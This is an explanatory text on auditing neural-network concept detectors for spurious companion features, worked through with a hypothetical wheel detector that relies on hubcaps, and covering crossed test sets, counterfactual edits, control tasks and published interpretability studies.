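| Feature | Share of wheel images | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Hubcap | 95% | 2% |
| Tyre | 98% | 3% |
| Car body | 97% | 40% |
| Road | 70% | 35% |
| Car dealer's watermark | 15% | 0% |

The watermark belongs on the list for the same reason as the copyright tag on the horse photos. It is uncommon, but every image that has it also contains a wheel.

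The counts have to come from these images, not from general knowledge about cars. Klein trained detectors for negative product reviews on examples in which 90 per cent of the negative reviews, and 10 per cent of the others, contained a chosen companion feature. One companion was negation, which is common in negative reviews anyway. The other was the first person ("I", "my"), which normally has nothing to do with a review's sentiment. The detectors relied more on the first person than on negation, so a companion can affect a detector even if it accompanies the concept only in the auditor's collection.

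A random sample of 59 pictures has a 95 per cent chance of including a feature found in one picture in 20, but the auditor still has to notice it.

### Companions that nobody listed

Software can suggest companions. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Choi and Lim kept 3,103 usable features, and GPT-4o named them all for about seven dollars.

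For each class of pictures, the tool separates features that belong to the class from features that only accompany it. It hides the part of the picture where a feature is active, then hides everything else, and each time checks how well CLIP matches the picture with the class name:

necessity = average of (match for the whole picture / match with the feature hidden)

sufficiency = average of (match with only the feature visible / match for the whole picture).

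In one picture of a freight car, the match was 0.25 for the whole picture, 0.20 with the train hidden and 0.27 with only the train visible. The average of the two ratios, 1.25 (0.25/0.20) and 1.08 (0.27/0.25), is high enough for the tool to treat the train as part of the class. Hiding the railway tracks made almost no difference, so the tool treats them as context. It flags context features that are unusually strong in a class as possible biases.

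Choi and Lim tested the tool on collections with known spurious features, checking the ten pictures it ranked highest for each one. All ten were correct on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++, where each of six classes has its own typical background, about seven in ten were correct, compared with six to seven in ten for the best earlier method. The tool also found correlations that nobody had labelled. For instance, about 75 per cent of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show the turtle on a beach.

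The sorting step would probably wrongly list hubcaps as part of the wheel. Hiding a hubcap hides most of the wheel's face, so the match with "wheel" would fall, and a hubcap visible on its own would probably still match "wheel" well. An auditor should therefore read the whole list of features, including those the tool labels legitimate. The list can contain only what CLIP represents, and the tool was weaker on textures and emotions than on objects.

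Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from a classifier's mistakes and need no labels for the companions. They cut pictures into patches and break the patches' activations down into recurring parts. For each mistake, they nudge the activations towards the right answer and record which parts appear or disappear. A rejected picture of a wheel already shows a wheel, so whatever the nudge adds is probably a companion. The score for a part is

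S is the average of the net share of missed wheels where the nudge adds the part and the net share of false alarms where the nudge removes the part.

If the nudge adds a "hubcap" part in 30 of 40 missed wheels and removes it in 16 of 20 false alarms, S is ½ (0.75 + 0.80), or about 0.78. The researchers treat any S above 0.55 as suspicious.

On Waterbirds, the parts above that threshold were mostly background. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent, while suppressing the same number of random parts lowered it slightly. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent, but the results of suppressing random parts varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. On coloured digits, suppression did not help and sometimes did harm. The method also works poorly for features spread over the whole picture, such as gender in a portrait.

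The method also needs plenty of mistakes. At the acceptance rates given below, 200 ordinary photographs would produce about 13 mistakes, and only about five would involve a bare wheel or a loose hubcap. If the photographs contained neither, the method would have almost no useful mistakes to analyze.

A counterfactual explainer, which alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, can also reveal an unlisted correlated feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows an example with a smile classifier, in which the explainer made a watermark more visible but didn't change the mouth.

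None of these tools can prove that the list is complete.

### Negatives with hubcaps

Since random photographs rarely contain hubcaps, the auditor looks for loose hubcaps, stacks of tyres, cars cropped above the wheels and empty roads.

Changing the negatives alone can remove much of the problem. In a difference of averages, the hubcap's contribution cancels if 95 per cent of both the positives and the negatives have hubcaps, even though bare wheels are still rare. But if the loose hubcaps all come from online shops, they will have white backgrounds. The detector may then learn that a white background means "not a wheel", so the new negatives need their own tally.

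Klein's results suggest that balancing the examples is worth the effort. When the companion feature was equally common with and without the concept in training, altering it barely changed the average score for biographies or product reviews. In restaurant reviews, however, detectors for a customer's opinion of the service still responded somewhat to the opinion of the food, apparently because the model represents the two in similar directions. Balancing the wheel examples may likewise not be enough if the network represents wheels and hubcaps similarly.

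The auditor collects 150 pictures each of wheels with hubcaps, bare wheels, loose hubcaps, and scenes with neither. In each group, 100 are for testing and 50 are for retraining the existing detector if it needs it.

### The crossed test set

The existing detector accepts these shares of the test pictures as wheels:

| | With hubcap | Without hubcap |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 96% | 30% |
| No wheel | 85% | 4% |

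From these four rates, the auditor can work out the detector's accuracy on any mixture of pictures. Let p be the share of wheel images with hubcaps and q the share of other images with hubcaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wheels accepted and the share of other pictures rejected, is

½ [0.96p + 0.30(1 − p)] + ½ [1 − 0.85q − 0.04(1 − q)].

In the original collection, 95 per cent of wheels and 2 per cent of other pictures have hubcaps (p = 0.95, q = 0.02). The detector accepts 92.7 per cent of the wheels and rejects 94.4 per cent of the other pictures, so its balanced accuracy is about 93.5 per cent. With four equal groups, p and q are both 0.5 and balanced accuracy falls to about 59 per cent. It would be 25 per cent in a collection where 5 per cent of wheels and 98 per cent of other pictures had hubcaps.

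The table also shows that the detector responds, on average, about four times as strongly to hubcaps as to wheels. Adding a hubcap raises acceptance by 66 points when there is a wheel and by 81 when there isn't, an average of 73.5. Adding a wheel raises it by 11 points when there is a hubcap and by 26 when there isn't, an average of 18.5.

With 100 pictures in each group, the standard error of either average effect is

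½ √(Σ r(1 − r) / 100) ≈ 0.032,

where r runs over the four acceptance rates. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 6 points either way: 67 to 80 points for the hubcap and 12 to 25 for the wheel. With 25 pictures per group it would be twice as wide, and the wheel's effect could be anywhere from 6 to 31 points. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, so ten photographs of the same car should not count as ten.

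Filling the groups is the hard part. Choi and Lim's tool can sort a class's pictures by whether the concept and its companion are strong or weak, which may help to find bare wheels in a large collection. But "weak" there means below the class average, so some of the wheels sorted as having weak hubcaps may have small hubcaps rather than none. Impurity scores and the segmentation score take less work, but they can't replace the groups because a hubcap detector can score well on both.

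A crossed test set can show only whether the detector relies on the companion feature the set was built to test. The groups may also differ in ways the auditor didn't intend. If most of the bare wheels were photographed in workshops, the detector may have rejected them because of the workshop. A test that only counts acceptances will also miss any effect of the hubcap on the score that doesn't push it across the threshold.

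### Taking off the hubcap

To deal with the last two problems, the auditor photographs the same wheel with and without its hubcap, from the same position, and compares the scores. Klein's measure of sensitivity to a companion is

(average change in score when only the companion changes) / (average gap in score between pictures with and without the concept),

with the companion equally common on both sides of the gap. In the first worked example, a wheel scored 6.4 with a hubcap and 3.2 without, a loose hubcap 4.6 and an ordinary random photograph 1.4. Taking off the hubcap changes the score by 3.2. Wheels average 4.8 and the other pictures 3.0, a gap of 1.8. The sensitivity is 3.2/1.8, or about 1.8, so the hubcap matters nearly twice as much as the wheel.

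Klein found large differences between detectors that ordinary tests would rate as equal, all trained on examples in which the concept and its companion matched 90 per cent of the time. In one language model, equally accurate detectors for service ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 in their sensitivity to the customer's opinion of the food, and detectors that distinguish surgeons from nurses ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 in their sensitivity to gender. An auditor with several candidate detectors can choose between them by their accuracy on the mismatched groups, here bare wheels and loose hubcaps. In Klein's tests, choosing this way lowered the average sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and to gender from 0.22 to 0.13, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on the mismatched groups is not enough by itself, because a detector for the absence of hubcaps would classify all of those pictures correctly.

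The auditor also needs placebo edits, such as removing the number plate, which change neither the wheel nor the hubcap. If removing the plate changes the score as much as removing the hubcap does, the detector is probably reacting to any edit.

Image editors make this easier but less reliable. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that accepts an edit only if the picture changes enough inside the chosen region and very little outside it. This check would reject an edit that repainted the whole car, but not one that replaced the hubcap with an implausible rim, because the rim is inside the region. Editors that push a picture straight across a classifier's boundary can also change several attributes at once. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one such edit changed hair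 colour, gender and makeup together.

Checking edits by machine doesn't remove the need to look at them. Klein had two language models review every text edit, and they accepted only 41 per cent of the restaurant edits. Two other models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged 12 to 22 per cent of them wrong.

### What a control task can catch

A detector with enough freedom can memorise its examples without the network having represented the concept at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained detectors to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A detector can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which.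 They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Detector | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger detector's extra tenth of a point may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. This is a good reason to prefer a linear detector when the accuracies are close.

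For wheels, the auditor could give each car model a random label as a control and test the detector on new photographs of the same models. Random labels for individual photographs would not work, since nothing learned from them could carry over to new pictures. If the detector scores 61 per cent on this control and 93.5 per cent on wheels, its selectivity is the difference, 32.5 percentage points.

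Such a test can prevent mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports six object-colour detectors that looked successful until the control detectors matched or beat them. In one case the scores were 0.824 for the real task and 0.882 for the control. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference between real and control scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because they don't let a word such as "love" be both a noun and a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the activations came from an untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the detector.

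The hubcap detector still passes the selectivity test, because it uses a feature that the network represents and that predicts the labels, rather than memorising them. High selectivity is not enough to show that the activations encode the target property when something else in them predicts the same labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in such cases by treating high selectivity as evidence that they do.

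*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control that suits this problem better. It is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For the original wheel photographs, this could be a rule that labels a picture "wheel" whenever it shows a hubcap. The rule accepts 95 per cent of the wheels and rejects 98 per cent of the other pictures, for a balanced accuracy of 96.5 per cent, compared with the detector's 93.5 per cent. Like the word counts for harmful requests, this control can show that the original test was too easy, but not what the detector uses.

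As a positive control, the auditor trains a network to recognise wheels, using images in which hubcaps are equally common with and without wheels, as in the matched controls for melanoma. The auditor can use this network to detect whether the audit misses wheels, but not to detect a fault that the audit and the control share, such as wrong hubcap labels.

### Use it, repair it or stop

The auditor should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Suppose a detector passes only if the 95 per cent interval for the hubcap's effect lies entirely below 10 points and the interval for the wheel's effect lies entirely above 70. The existing detector fails both tests, so the auditor retrains it on the 200 reserved pictures. The retrained detector accepts 93 per cent of wheels with hubcaps, 88 per cent of bare wheels, 9 per cent of loose hubcaps and 5 per cent of pictures with neither.

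| | Existing detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, original collection | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, crossed test set | 59% | 92% |
| Average effect of the hubcap | 73.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Average effect of the wheel | 18.5 points | 83.5 points |

The two detectors are hard to tell apart on the original collection. The interval for the hubcap's effect now runs from about −1 to 9.9 points, so the new detector narrowly passes. If it had failed and the auditor had kept retraining until a detector passed, the auditor would have needed to confirm the final result on fresh pictures, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

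Collecting new images is the right response when the definition is clear and the auditor can fill all four groups.

Redefining the concept makes sense when people can't agree on the labels, or when the question doesn't require separating the wheel from the hubcap. An auditor studying a network for showroom photographs might only need "wheel with its hubcap on", and should then report the result under that name. If the auditor instead renamed the existing detector "hubcap", it would need its own tests as a hubcap detector. It would be right about hubcaps in 87 per cent of the crossed test pictures, but wheels would still shift its response by 18.5 points.

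The auditor should abandon the audit of "wheel" if searching, staging and careful editing can't fill a necessary group, or if detectors trained on balanced images keep failing in every layer. Even if the detectors fail, the network may represent wheels in a way that no linear detector can find. The auditor can report that the question remains open, which is better than reporting a TCAV score for an unknown mixture.

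Even the retrained detector shows only that a layer contains information about wheels, not that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a detector for true statements in a language model answering "True" or "False". They broke the activations into features and ranked these by their alignment with the detector and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top features. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

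Measures of whether an explanation matches the network also need testing. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja replaced parts of a perfect explanation with random values, which should lower its score. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score after they randomised the importance of each concept, and another rated a fully random explanation above the perfect one. They also distrust tests that delete a concept from the activations, because the deletion may be incomplete or produce activations that no real picture would.

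For wheels, an auditor can run a more direct test without a detector. They can photograph cars on blocks, with the wheels on and then off, and see whether the network's "car" score falls.
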